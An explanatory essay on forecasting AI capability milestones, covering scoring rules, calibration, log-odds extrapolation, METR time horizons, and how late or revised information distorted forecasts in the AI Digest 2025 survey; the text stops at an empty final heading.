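# Forecasting AI milestones when information arrives late, errors are correlated and progress changes pace

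## Milestones, probability forecasts and how they are scored

AI forecasting means putting probabilities on what AI systems will be able to do, and how widely people will use them, at some future date. Forecasts are built around milestones, which are stated levels of capability or deployment whose arrival somebody can check. Examples include a score of 50% on a named benchmark (a fixed set of test problems with a marking scheme) and revenue of $100 billion a year at a named company. "Human-level AI" becomes a milestone only when somebody specifies what would count as reaching it.

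Most of the milestones people forecast are fairly mundane. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited predictions on topics including benchmark scores, revenues and public opinion. It also reported that in the previous year's exercise, the median forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how prominent AI would become as a public concern.

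Such comparisons depend on resolution, the decision on how a question came out, and on a resolution rule fixed before the forecasts came in. Good rules take work to write. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere reports a colleague's count of at least five working definitions of human-level AI. Even computing operations per dollar is ambiguous, because the figure depends on the numerical precision of the operations and on whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two.

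The time horizon, which is heavily used in forecasting AI milestones, needs the same care. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. Asking whether "the time horizon" will pass 24 hours by December is ambiguous, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives figures at success rates of 50% and 80%, and from an older and a newer set of tasks. METR also gives no figure for some models on its list of recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. A usable rule names the success rate and the task set, and states whether the date that counts is the model's release or the publication of the measurement.

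A forecaster's information set is everything they could have known on the day they made the forecast. It includes published results that they overlooked, but not results that a laboratory had obtained and not yet released.

### Three forms of one question

Forecasters usually ask whether a milestone will happen by a given date, when it will happen, or what value the underlying quantity will have on a given date. They answer the first question with a single probability, the second with a probability distribution over dates, and the third with a probability distribution over values.

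All three forms appear in the literature. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced METR's measure, extended the measure's trend to forecast the date when the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours), and put it between mid-2028 and mid-2031. It also gave the same extrapolation in by-date form, as a milestone to expect within five years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) instead forecast a value on a date, about 4.4 units by October 2028 on its own capability scale.

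The forms are interchangeable because a record does not fall. Write X(t) for the best score anyone has achieved by date t, and T for the first date on which that score is at least x. Then T falls on or before t exactly when X(t) is at least x, so

P(T ≤ t) = P(X(t) ≥ x).

Suppose the best score on a benchmark today is 40%, and the milestone is 50%. A forecaster expects the score to climb at a constant but unknown rate, which is normally distributed with a mean of 20 percentage points a year and a standard deviation of 10. The score in one year then has a normal distribution with mean 60 and standard deviation 10. The chance of reaching 50% within the year is the chance that the yearly gain is at least 10 points, which is 84%. If T is the time until the milestone is reached, in years, then P(T ≤ t) = Φ(2 − 1/t), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The median arrival time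 is half a year, and the chance of arrival within two years is 93%. The milestone has a 2% chance of never being reached, because the rate might be zero or less.

So a forecaster who gives 84% for "by next December" and also names a median date two years away has made a mistake, and this identity is the quickest way to find it. The identity assumes that recorded results are not revised. If somebody later corrects the benchmark, X can go down, and the three answers may no longer agree.

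### Scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, which can be either a reward or a penalty. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats scores as rewards. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) treats them as penalties and describes that as the more common choice in recent work. Scores here are penalties, so lower is better.

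For a yes-or-no question, let p be the probability of "yes", and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The two standard scores are

Brier score = (p − y)²

log score = −ln(probability given to what actually happened).

Take a forecast of 30% for an event that then happens. The Brier score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. The log score is −ln 0.3 = 1.20. Had the event failed to happen, the same forecast would have cost 0.09 and 0.36. (Some authors sum the Brier score over both "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure, so it is worth checking the convention before comparing numbers from two sources.)

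| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not | Log, event happens | Log, event does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that a log score calculated with base-2 logarithms can be read as bits of information, so an event that a forecaster had put at 30% provides 1.74 bits when it occurs. If the events are independent, the sum of a forecaster's log scores equals the log score for the whole sequence of outcomes.

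Both scores are strictly proper. A score is proper if forecasters can expect no better result than the one they get by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse in expectation. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Somebody believes the probability is p and reports q. Their expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

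The forecaster cannot change the term p(1 − p). The remaining term, (q − p)², is zero at q = p and positive everywhere else. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) draws the same conclusion from the same expression.

Some scoring rules lack this property. If the penalty is the absolute distance |q − y| instead of its square, the expected penalty is p + q(1 − 2p), and a forecaster who believes 30% minimizes it by reporting 0%. Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% is a less serious flaw. That count is proper but not strictly proper, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out, because it treats 51% and 99% alike.

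Waghmare and Ziegel warn that two proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so propriety does not settle which score to use. They report that the forecasting platform Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score. Suppose the true chance of some abrupt AI milestone is 2% a year, and one forecaster says 0.01% while another says 10%. In expectation, the Brier score puts the first forecaster ahead, with an excess penalty of 0.0004 against 0.0064. The log score puts the second ahead, with 0.05 against 0.09, because it heavily penalizes forecasts that are nearly certain and wrong. A forecast of exactly zero for something that happens gets an infinite log score but a Brier score of 1. For milestones that matter mostly because they might come as a surprise, the log score's severity seems to me the better fit, though it does let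 one careless zero outweigh an otherwise good record.

Questions about a value need a score for a whole distribution. The usual one is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{outcome ≤ x})² dx,

where F(x) is the forecast probability that the value is at most x, and the second term is 1 if the outcome is at most x and 0 otherwise. The integrand is a Brier score. For every possible threshold x, the CRPS takes the yes-or-no question "will the value be at most x?", scores it, and adds up the results. It comes out in the units of the quantity itself, and for a forecast that names one number with certainty it reduces to the absolute error.

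For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation s, Gneiting and Raftery give a closed form, which in penalty terms is

CRPS = s · [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ], with z = (outcome − μ)/s,

where φ is the normal density. The forecaster above expected a benchmark score of 60%, give or take 10 points. Suppose the score comes in at 75%. Then z = 1.5 and the CRPS is 9.9 points. The table compares other forecasters who had the same central guess but more or less confidence in it.

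| Forecast (mean 60%) | CRPS if the score is 75% | CRPS if the score is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of 60% | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| Standard deviation 3 | 13.3 | 0.7 |
| Standard deviation 10 | 9.9 | 2.3 |
| Standard deviation 20 | 9.0 | 4.7 |

The log score also works for distributions, using the probability density at the outcome instead of the probability. The forecast with standard deviation 10 has a log score of 4.35. The log score depends only on the density at the outcome itself, whereas the CRPS also rewards probability placed close to the outcome.

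A low average score means little unless we know which questions it covers. Gneiting and Raftery stress that scores are directly comparable only over the same set of forecast situations, because otherwise differences in skill are hard to separate from differences in how predictable the events were. For example, someone who forecasts only benchmarks that are nearly solved will score well because those questions are easy. Later sections discuss the complications of scoring forecasts before the deadline and of scoring several related questions jointly.

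### Calibration, and why one outcome cannot show it

Forecasters are calibrated if events happen as often as their probabilities imply. About 30% of the milestones they put at 30% arrive, and about 80% of outcomes fall inside their 80% intervals. Gneiting and Raftery describe calibration as a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, and pair it with sharpness, the concentration of the forecasts, which can be measured before any question resolves. Forecasters need both, because if 30% of milestones arrive on time, someone who gives every milestone a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which ones will be on time.

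A single outcome cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated, because calibration compares stated probabilities with frequencies, and one event has a frequency of either 0 or 1. A milestone forecast at 30% would arrive three times in ten if the forecast were exactly right and eight times in ten if the right figure were 80%, so its arrival is consistent with both. With n independent questions, all at 30%, the share that come true has a standard error of √(0.21/n), which is 46 percentage points for one question, 10 for twenty and under 5 for a hundred. Distinguishing a true rate of 30% from one of 40% at two standard errors takes about 84 questions. Hardly any AI forecasters have 84 resolved questions at one probability level, and questions that share a cause provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

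Rare events make this problem worse. Sempere imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year, which takes fifty years to arrive on average. Until it does, people who say roughly 0% have a better record than people who say 2%. Under the Brier score, their lead grows by about 0.0004 each quiet year, and they lose about 0.04 when the event comes. A short record from a calm period is therefore weak evidence that "nothing much will change" was a good forecast.

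### Choosing the scale on which to extrapolate

The straight-line forecast for the benchmark was convenient, but it soon assigns probability to impossible scores. After two years, it has a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 20 points, which puts a 16% probability on scores above 100%.

The remedy is to extrapolate in log-odds. The odds of a score s are s/(1 − s), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio, which runs from minus to plus infinity as s goes from 0% to 100%. A move from 40% to 60% multiplies the odds by 2.25. If that move takes one year and the odds keep growing by the same factor each year, the score reaches 77% two years after it was 40%, 88% after three and 97% after five. A straight line gives 80%, 100% and 140%. The same factor raises a score of 2% to only 4.4%, so scores on a new, very hard test can barely change while models improve at an ordinary pace.

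There is a reason beyond tidiness to expect this shape. Ho and colleagues model the score of an AI system on a benchmark as

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the system's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α a slope for how closely the problems are bunched in difficulty, and σ the S-shaped logistic function, which converts log-odds back into a probability. Taking log-odds of both sides leaves α(C − D), a straight line in capability. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with no information about dates, and found that the capability of the leading models rose roughly linearly over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). If capability is linear in time, then so are the log-odds of any one score. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) builds some of its forecasts in the same two steps, fitting a straight line to a general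 capability measure and then an S-curve from that measure to the benchmark.

The method needs the true floor and ceiling of the scores. On a four-option multiple-choice test, guessing scores 25% on average, so a raw score of 40% is only a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Errors in the answer key lower the ceiling. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rescales scores for both before fitting. It estimated the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, at 40% or more.

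Using log-odds also doesn't make a forecast reliable if it is made too early. Sandberg (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, found that S-curves fitted to time series tend to predict poorly unless the data cover both sides of the inflection point. Knowing a benchmark's ceiling helps, but the slope is still close to a guess while every model scores near zero. Ho and colleagues think this leads them to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

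Revenue and time horizons can't fall below zero, have no obvious upper limit and tend to grow by percentages, so the plain logarithm is the right scale for them. Kwa and colleagues estimated that time horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019. Starting from the 110 minutes they measured for OpenAI's model o3 in 2025, that pace gives 373 minutes after one year and about 21 hours after two. A linear forecast, which adds the first year's gain of 263 minutes again in the second year, gives under 11 hours.

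### What the time horizon and the ECI measure

To get a time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks several times each. The original set had 170 tasks, from about a second of human work to 30 hours. A fitted curve relates success to length:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the human time for the task, β is the steepness, and h is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the curve crosses one half. For the models in the 2025 paper the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter. The figure describes how hard the tasks are, measured in human time. It is not how long a model can work alone, and METR warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do a day of anybody's job, because its tasks are self-contained, automatically marked and mostly about software. Since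 May 2026 it has also labelled measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the newest models are close to the end of the ruler or past it.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's running version of the statistical model in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It gives each AI model one capability number, based on scores from some 40 benchmarks, with at least four required per model. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. At the index's launch, a gain of 5 points went with roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The choice of a logistic curve implies that equal steps on the index are equal gains in ability, but nobody has an independent way to check this. A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored well above its predicted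 score on a coding benchmark, and that several Claude models scored below theirs on a benchmark that uses images.

A forecaster can use these tools honestly and carefully and still be badly wrong, and a bad score does not show why. Suppose several milestones resolve a year before every forecaster's median date. One possible cause is late information. A result may already have been true but unknown when the forecast was made, because a laboratory had not published it or METR was still running its tests. A better estimate of the present would then have helped. A second possibility is that the errors are correlated because one cause moved several outcomes. For example, a single strong model might break records in mathematics and coding and also bring in new revenue. Five misses may then count for little more than one. A third is that the process itself changed, so that even an accurate baseline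 and a trend that was correct up to last month would have produced a wrong forecast. Kwa and colleagues raised this possibility when o3 came in above their long-run trend line. The three can occur together, and a forecaster who mistakes one for another will correct the wrong part of the forecast.

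## Information that exists but has not reached the forecaster

Forecasters extrapolate from a baseline, the current value of the quantity they are forecasting. A baseline is outdated if better results already exist. This usually happens because of reporting delay, the time between an event and its publication.

### Four dates for one capability

A capability first exists inside a company. Later the company announces it, outsiders measure it, and a forecasting question resolves on it. These events can be months apart, but forecasters often treat them as if they happened on the same date.

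In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, where the best published score had been 2%. OpenAI had the result before then. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, published its own test of o3 on 18 April 2025, and *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that the model did worse than OpenAI had stated. The highest score for o3 in Epoch AI's data is about 18.7%. OpenAI may have given the model more computing power or tested it on a different subset of the problems. The milestone "a model scores 20% on FrontierMath" was reached in December 2024 if developers' own figures count, but o3 never reached it if only Epoch AI's runs count.

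Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, which was a particular reason to want an outside measurement. Developers' figures are usually more accurate than in this case. Epoch AI compared developers' reported scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with its own runs and found that most agreed closely. A forecaster who ignored every announcement until someone confirmed it would therefore mostly be discarding good information.

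Forecasters sometimes have to wait for independent test results even when the testing precedes a model's release. The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1 before its release and shared their first findings with the company. OpenAI released the model on 5 December 2024, but the public didn't learn the results until 18 December, when NIST, the US standards agency that housed the American institute, published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Anthropic spent much of 2025 quietly entering its Claude models in hacking competitions designed for humans, and described the results that August in *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025).

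The o1 result became public on 18 December. Leaving it out hurts a forecast made on 10 December as much as one made on 10 January, but only the January forecaster made a mistake, because they could have read the result.

Information can still be missing when a question resolves. One 2025 question was about the best score by the end of the year on RE-Bench, METR's set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems. The answer was 1.13, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored on five of the seven problems. Epoch AI considers it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have scored higher if anybody had tested them, so the official outcome may understate what models could do by then.

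### Nowcasting

A nowcast is an estimate of the present value of a quantity whose latest data are not yet published. Epidemiologists rely on nowcasts because reports of new cases take days or weeks to arrive, which makes the most recent days look quieter than they were. The simplest method divides the number of reports received so far by the share that normally arrives in that time:

estimated total = n / F(d),

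where n is the number of reports about events that happened d days ago, and F(d) is the share of such reports that normally arrive within d days.

The same method works for counts of AI results. Suppose evaluators publish 20% of their eventual results on a model within one month of its release, 50% within two months and 80% within three. These figures and the counts in the table are invented.

| Models released | Results published so far | Share normally published by now | Estimated total | Standard error |
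|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months ago | 16 | 80% | 20 | 2 |
| Two months ago | 9 | 50% | 18 | 4 |
| One month ago | 3 | 20% | 15 | 8 |

The corrected counts are roughly level, while the raw counts fall from 16 to 3, as if testing had nearly stopped. Assuming each result arrives independently of the others, the standard error of a corrected count is √(n(1 − F))/F. It grows quickly for recent months because each published result then represents several missing ones.

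If no reports have arrived, the formula gives an estimate of zero, even when very little time has passed. A forecaster who knows how many results a normal month produces can do better. If a normal month eventually produces an average of 18 results, and the count follows a Poisson distribution, then the number still to come has a mean of 18(1 − F), regardless of how many have already arrived. For the newest month, the expected total is the 3 results already reported plus 14.4 still to come, or about 17.

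The share F also needs to be estimated carefully. For recent models, only the quick reports have appeared, so the average delay seen so far is too short. Forecasters can instead estimate F from models old enough that nearly all reports have arrived, but this assumes that publication habits have not changed since.

Most milestone questions are about a record, and this correction does not work for records. Dividing a best score of 35% by 0.8 gives a meaningless number. A record is the maximum of a set of scores, so missing scores can make the published record too low but never too high, even when the average of the published scores is accurate. If ten models have scores drawn from a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, the expected record is 65.4. If only five of them, picked at random, have published scores, their expected average is still 50 but their expected record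 is 61.6. In practice the gap is likely to be wider, because the missing results tend to belong to the newest models, which tend to be the best.

A nowcast of a record therefore starts from a list of models that exist but have no published score. Give each one a probability distribution for its score Sᵢ. If the scores are independent, then for any x at or above the published record,

P(true record ≤ x) = P(S₁ ≤ x) × P(S₂ ≤ x) × …

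and for any lower x the probability is zero. Suppose the published record is 35%, and one untested model is expected to score 35%, give or take 6 points. The expected true record is 37.4%, because the model can raise the record and cannot reduce it. With two such models it is 39.1%.

When nobody can list the untested models, forecasters can make a rougher correction by multiplying the usual growth rate by the usual delay. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, put the recent growth of the top ECI score at 15.5 points a year when she reviewed her forecasts on Planned Obsolescence. At that pace, a three-month delay hides about 4 points. Luck in testing has the opposite effect, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the ability of the model that achieved it. On a small benchmark, the two effects can be similar in size.

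### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The best-documented case of forecasters working from late information is a survey that AI Digest, a publisher of AI explainers, and researchers at AI Futures Project ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reported 421 respondents after filtering the data and summarised their answers while 2025 was still under way. Epoch AI published an analysis once the outcomes were known.

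The respondents came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and they were not a representative sample of any group. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from such machines.

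The survey had eleven questions, all optional. For the questions on benchmarks and revenue, respondents read a description of the measure and the latest known figures, then gave a median forecast for 31 December 2025. They could also give an interval meant to contain the outcome with 80% probability. The group forecast is the median of their medians.

| Question | Baseline in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
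|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = strong reference solution) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (40 tasks from professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
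| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7B | $16B | $30.4B | 58% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | under 0.5% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The other four questions concerned OpenAI's own risk ratings, which ran from low to critical. The median respondent gave 60% to a rating of at least medium for cybersecurity and 65% to the same for model autonomy, and both happened. The median was 30% for a rating of high on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 40% for a rating of high on persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its rating system and dropped persuasion from it, so that question could not be resolved. Binksmith and colleagues expected the same to happen to the question on chemical and biological risks, but Epoch AI's final account lists it as a yes because of GPT-5.2. On the three resolved questions, the medians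 have an average Brier score of 0.26. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, but three questions are far too few to show a meaningful difference.

The group predicted benchmark results well, except on Cybench. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted these results about as well as those who expected such machines later, and Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference between the two. The group underestimated revenue by a factor of 1.9 and overestimated public concern by a factor of 3.2.

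The last column of the table shows coverage, which would be about 80% if respondents were calibrated. Coverage was lowest for revenue and second lowest for Cybench, the two questions for which the survey gave an outdated baseline throughout, so the outdated baselines may have lowered coverage. Respondents could have allowed for the delay in the revenue figures, because the survey dated them, but the survey presented 35% as the current Cybench record. With only seven questions, this pattern could be due to chance, and the hundred or so intervals on each question are all scored against the same outcome, so they are not independent evidence.

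### Before and after o3

OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the survey opened. According to AI Futures Project, the final leaderboard has 138 people who forecast before the announcement and 275 who forecast after it, so the two groups can be compared, which is rarely possible with surveys.

The largest change was on FrontierMath. Binksmith and colleagues report that o3's 24% was already above the median that earlier respondents had given for the end of 2025. A year of expected progress had taken place within the month. (OpenAI claimed about 25%. The survey's 24% was the organisers' estimate of what o3 would score within their limit on cost.)

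Epoch AI describes the median forecast before the o3 announcement as about 30% too low and the median after it as about 10% too high. These must be percentage points, because 24% exceeded the earlier median, so the two medians were near 11% and 50%. The analysis suggests that the later respondents read slightly too much into o3, and its author says he made the same mistake in his own forecast.

Another possible explanation is the baseline. The 24% came from OpenAI's internal tests, but the question resolved on Epoch AI's, where scores tend to be somewhat lower. Moving from 24% to 50% multiplies the odds by 3.2. Applying the same factor to the 18.7% in Epoch AI's data gives 42%, close to the actual 40.7%. This calculation is not in the analysis, and it relies on approximate medians and a measurement published after the survey closed. It shows that a group can overshoot without being wrong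 about the pace of progress if the baseline and the outcome come from different tests.

Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified had a similar problem. OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3, but Binksmith and colleagues did not count that score because it allowed five attempts per problem and the question allowed one. By their rules, the record at the end of December was 62%. A forecaster who started from 71.7% and gave the median forecast of 88% expected the odds of solving a problem to grow 2.9-fold. The same growth from 62% leads to about 83%, and the outcome was 80.9%. Epoch AI notes that some respondents still reasoned from 55%, so the 71.7% baseline cannot explain the whole group's error. Others also forecast too high from the o3 figure. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reports that the scenario AI 2027 started from 72% and predicted 85% by the middle of 2025, when the best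 actual score was 74.5%.

Different people answered before and after the announcement, and the organisers updated some of the reference figures several weeks into the survey, so this comparison is not an experiment. The jump on FrontierMath is too big for these problems to matter much, but they might matter for smaller differences.

### Cybench: 35% or 45%

The survey gave 35% as the best score on Cybench, from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. US AISI and UK AISI had already measured 45% for o1. Binksmith and colleagues say they did not know of this result during the survey.

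Both figures are for ten attempts at each task. On a single attempt, o1 solved 34.5% and the Claude model 29.8%. The resolution rules accept the best of up to ten attempts, so 45% was the right baseline. Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* reproduces these rules for a matching prediction market. If the rules had allowed only one attempt, the survey's 35% would have been correct by accident.

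The difference between 45% and 35% matters here even though the institutes attach a standard error of 8 points to the 45%. That error describes the uncertainty about how well o1 would do on new tasks of the same kind, but the forecasting question was about these 40 tasks. On these, o1 solved every task that any other tested model solved, plus three more.

The effect of the outdated figure can be estimated with the log-odds method. (The arithmetic here is this author's own and was not part of the survey or its analysis.) Respondents went from 35% to a median of 62%:

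odds at 35% = 0.35/0.65 = 0.54

odds at 62% = 0.62/0.38 = 1.63

growth in the odds = 1.63/0.54 = 3.03.

A score of 45% corresponds to odds of 0.82. Multiplying those odds by 3.03 gives 2.48, which corresponds to a score of 71%. The actual score was 82%, so a correct baseline would have reduced the miss from 20 points to 11. In log-odds, the wrong baseline accounts for about two-fifths of the error.

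The calculation assumes that respondents would have kept the same growth factor. Some may have picked 62% because it felt right, in which case a better baseline would have changed nothing. Those who extrapolated a trend would have moved further than 71%, because a baseline is also the last point on the trend line. Take a forecaster who draws a straight line through a value y₀ from a years ago and the present value y, and extends it H years:

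forecast = y + (H/a)(y − y₀).

If the stated y is too low by δ, the forecast is too low by δ(1 + H/a), where H is the number of years ahead being forecast and a is the number of years of history. With one year of history and a forecast one year ahead, the forecast is too low by 2δ.

Epoch AI gives two other reasons for the Cybench miss, based on the few dozen respondents who explained their forecasts. Some reasoned from how hard the tasks looked instead of extrapolating. Others expected companies to hide high scores, since these would show that their models were good at cyberattacks. Those reasons could well explain the remaining 11 points.

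### Revenue: $4.7 billion or $6.4 billion

The $4.7 billion in annualized revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) was a sum of figures from different months. Binksmith and colleagues list $3.6 billion for OpenAI in August 2024, a projected $1 billion for Anthropic at the end of the year, and $0.1 billion for xAI in November. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at about $0.9 billion at the end of 2024, or $6.4 billion together, excluding xAI, which was too small to matter.

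The median of $16 billion implies 3.4-fold growth from the stated baseline. Applying the same growth to $6.4 billion, as in the Cybench calculation, gives about $22 billion. The outcome was $30.4 billion.

Epoch AI's analysis suggests that the baseline was the lesser problem. Many respondents assumed in their explanations that revenue would grow two- or threefold in a year. Even threefold growth from the correct baseline gives only $19.2 billion, and actual growth was about 4.8-fold. The analysis also considers whether respondents confused annualized revenue with full-year revenue. Of 33 explanations, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue, two to the full year, and 22 were too vague to tell.

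Cotra, who came third in the survey and forecast revenue of $17 billion, gives more weight to the baseline. She recalls on Planned Obsolescence that she misread the question as asking about the full year, but that she probably got her number by multiplying the survey's baseline, so the misreading made no difference. She had heard from other sources that revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year. Her best guess was that the survey's 2024 figure was too low, and that with a correct one her forecast would have been only somewhat too pessimistic.

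The share of the miss explained by the baseline depends partly on the scale. In dollars, the baseline explains $6 billion of the $14 billion miss, or about 43%. On the logarithmic scale, it explains 48%. Faster growth explains the larger share on both scales, consistent with the analysis, but only narrowly on the logarithmic scale.

Both also make the doubtful assumption that respondents would have kept the same growth rate after seeing the correct baseline. By the survey's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $1.7 billion at the end of 2023. Growth from there to the stated baseline of $4.7 billion is 2.8-fold, which fits the "two- or threefold" in the explanations, but growth to the correct baseline of $6.4 billion is 3.8-fold. The outdated baseline left out some of the growth that had already happened. Someone who repeated the previous year's growth would have forecast $13 billion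 from the stated baseline and $24 billion from the correct one. Even with the correct baseline, the forecast would have been well short of $30.4 billion.

A careful respondent could have corrected most of this error while answering the survey. The survey listed OpenAI's annualized revenue as $1.6 billion in December 2023 and $3.6 billion in August 2024, a 2.25-fold rise in eight months. Four more months of growth at that pace would multiply revenue by 1.5, giving $5.4 billion for December 2024, close to the $5.5 billion reported later. This nowcast uses only figures that respondents had in front of them. It depends on the period chosen, because extrapolating the slower growth between June and August 2024 would have given only $4.0 billion. A respondent would therefore have needed a wide interval, but most of it would have been above the August figure.

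### Allowing for what companies keep private

Extrapolating an outdated revenue figure forward by four months is fairly safe, because revenue seldom stops growing suddenly. It is harder to account for results that a company may have without any public evidence of them.

Some allowance for unpublished results seems justified, because companies regularly know more than they have published. A private result can only leave the true record at or above the published one, so the direction of the error is known. Most questions resolve on published results, and most of what companies have today will be public within a year. A forecaster looking that far ahead can therefore allow for private results without knowing what they are.

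Guessing about private information may add more error to a forecast than it removes. Some Cybench respondents expected companies to conceal high scores, and this made their forecasts worse. They may have been right that strong results would exist, but they were wrong about companies' willingness to publish them. Epoch AI suspects that the same reasoning played a small part in the low forecasts for OpenAI's rating on chemical and biological risks. Forecasters can cite secrecy as a reason to raise a forecast, because unpublished results exist, or to lower it, because companies may never publish them, so they can justify almost any number.

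Whether the objection holds depends on the size of the correction. Suppose private results put the true baseline m points above the published one on average, and a forecaster adds a correction of g points. The part of the expected squared error that the correction affects changes from m² to (m − g)², which is an improvement whenever g is between zero and 2m. If the real gap is 4 points, any upward correction of less than 8 points helps.

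However, forecasters' guesses vary. Suppose they are right on average but have a standard deviation of 6 points. Adding the full guess then gives an expected squared error of 36, against 16 for adding nothing, so the objection holds against adding the full guess. Adding a quarter of the guess gives 11, which is lower than both. A small correction in the known direction is therefore easier to defend than a large one or none.

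For ordinary delays, forecasters can estimate the size of that correction by looking up how long after a model's release its scores on a given benchmark usually appear, and how much the record usually rises in that time. They have little evidence for estimating the effect of deliberate secrecy, because they can only study secrets that eventually came out, and those provide no information about the ones that never will. If a question is about published scores, it seems better to correct only for the usual delay. If it is about what a company can do internally, the forecaster has to guess at what is being kept secret, and a wider distribution reflects that uncertainty.

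Survey writers can help distinguish forecasters who are wrong about the present from those who are wrong about the pace of progress. They can print the date of each baseline and ask respondents what they believe the true value is today as well as what it will be in December. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, opened a survey on 20 April 2026 that included METR's time horizon at 80% success. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the baseline at launch as 1.5 hours and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year as 3.4 hours. On 8 May, when the survey was nearly over, METR added a result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which early respondents could not have seen.

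## Measurements that are revised or replaced

Some measurements reach forecasters late, and others arrive but are later revised. METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its tracker on 20 February 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker, who remembered the model's 50% time horizon as about 14.5 hours. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its statistics, and the figure fell to 11 hours 59 minutes. Suppose a question had asked whether METR would credit any model with a time horizon of 12 hours by the end of February. The answer would have been yes for eleven days, until the correction put the figure one minute short. A perfect nowcast would not have helped, because the answer depends on which version of the data the question uses.

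### Data vintages

Economists have long had this problem, because statistical agencies keep revising their figures for output and employment. Dean Croushore and Tom Stark responded by creating a real-time data set for macroeconomists, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia maintains. Each row is a period, such as the first quarter of 1990, and each column is a data vintage, the version of a data series as it stood on a particular date, before later revisions. A fair test of a forecasting method uses only the vintage that existed on the day of the forecast.

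Question writers have to choose whether a question resolves on the first published value or on a corrected one. The first published value settles the question quickly and permanently, but forecasters then have to predict the evaluator's mistakes as well as the model's ability. Corrected values are closer to what people want to know. Because corrections can continue indefinitely, a question that uses them needs a date after which further corrections don't count.

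Forecasters also need a baseline from the right version of the data. If a horizon is later cut by 20%, a forecast that started from it began about a third of a doubling too high.

### The correction of March 2026

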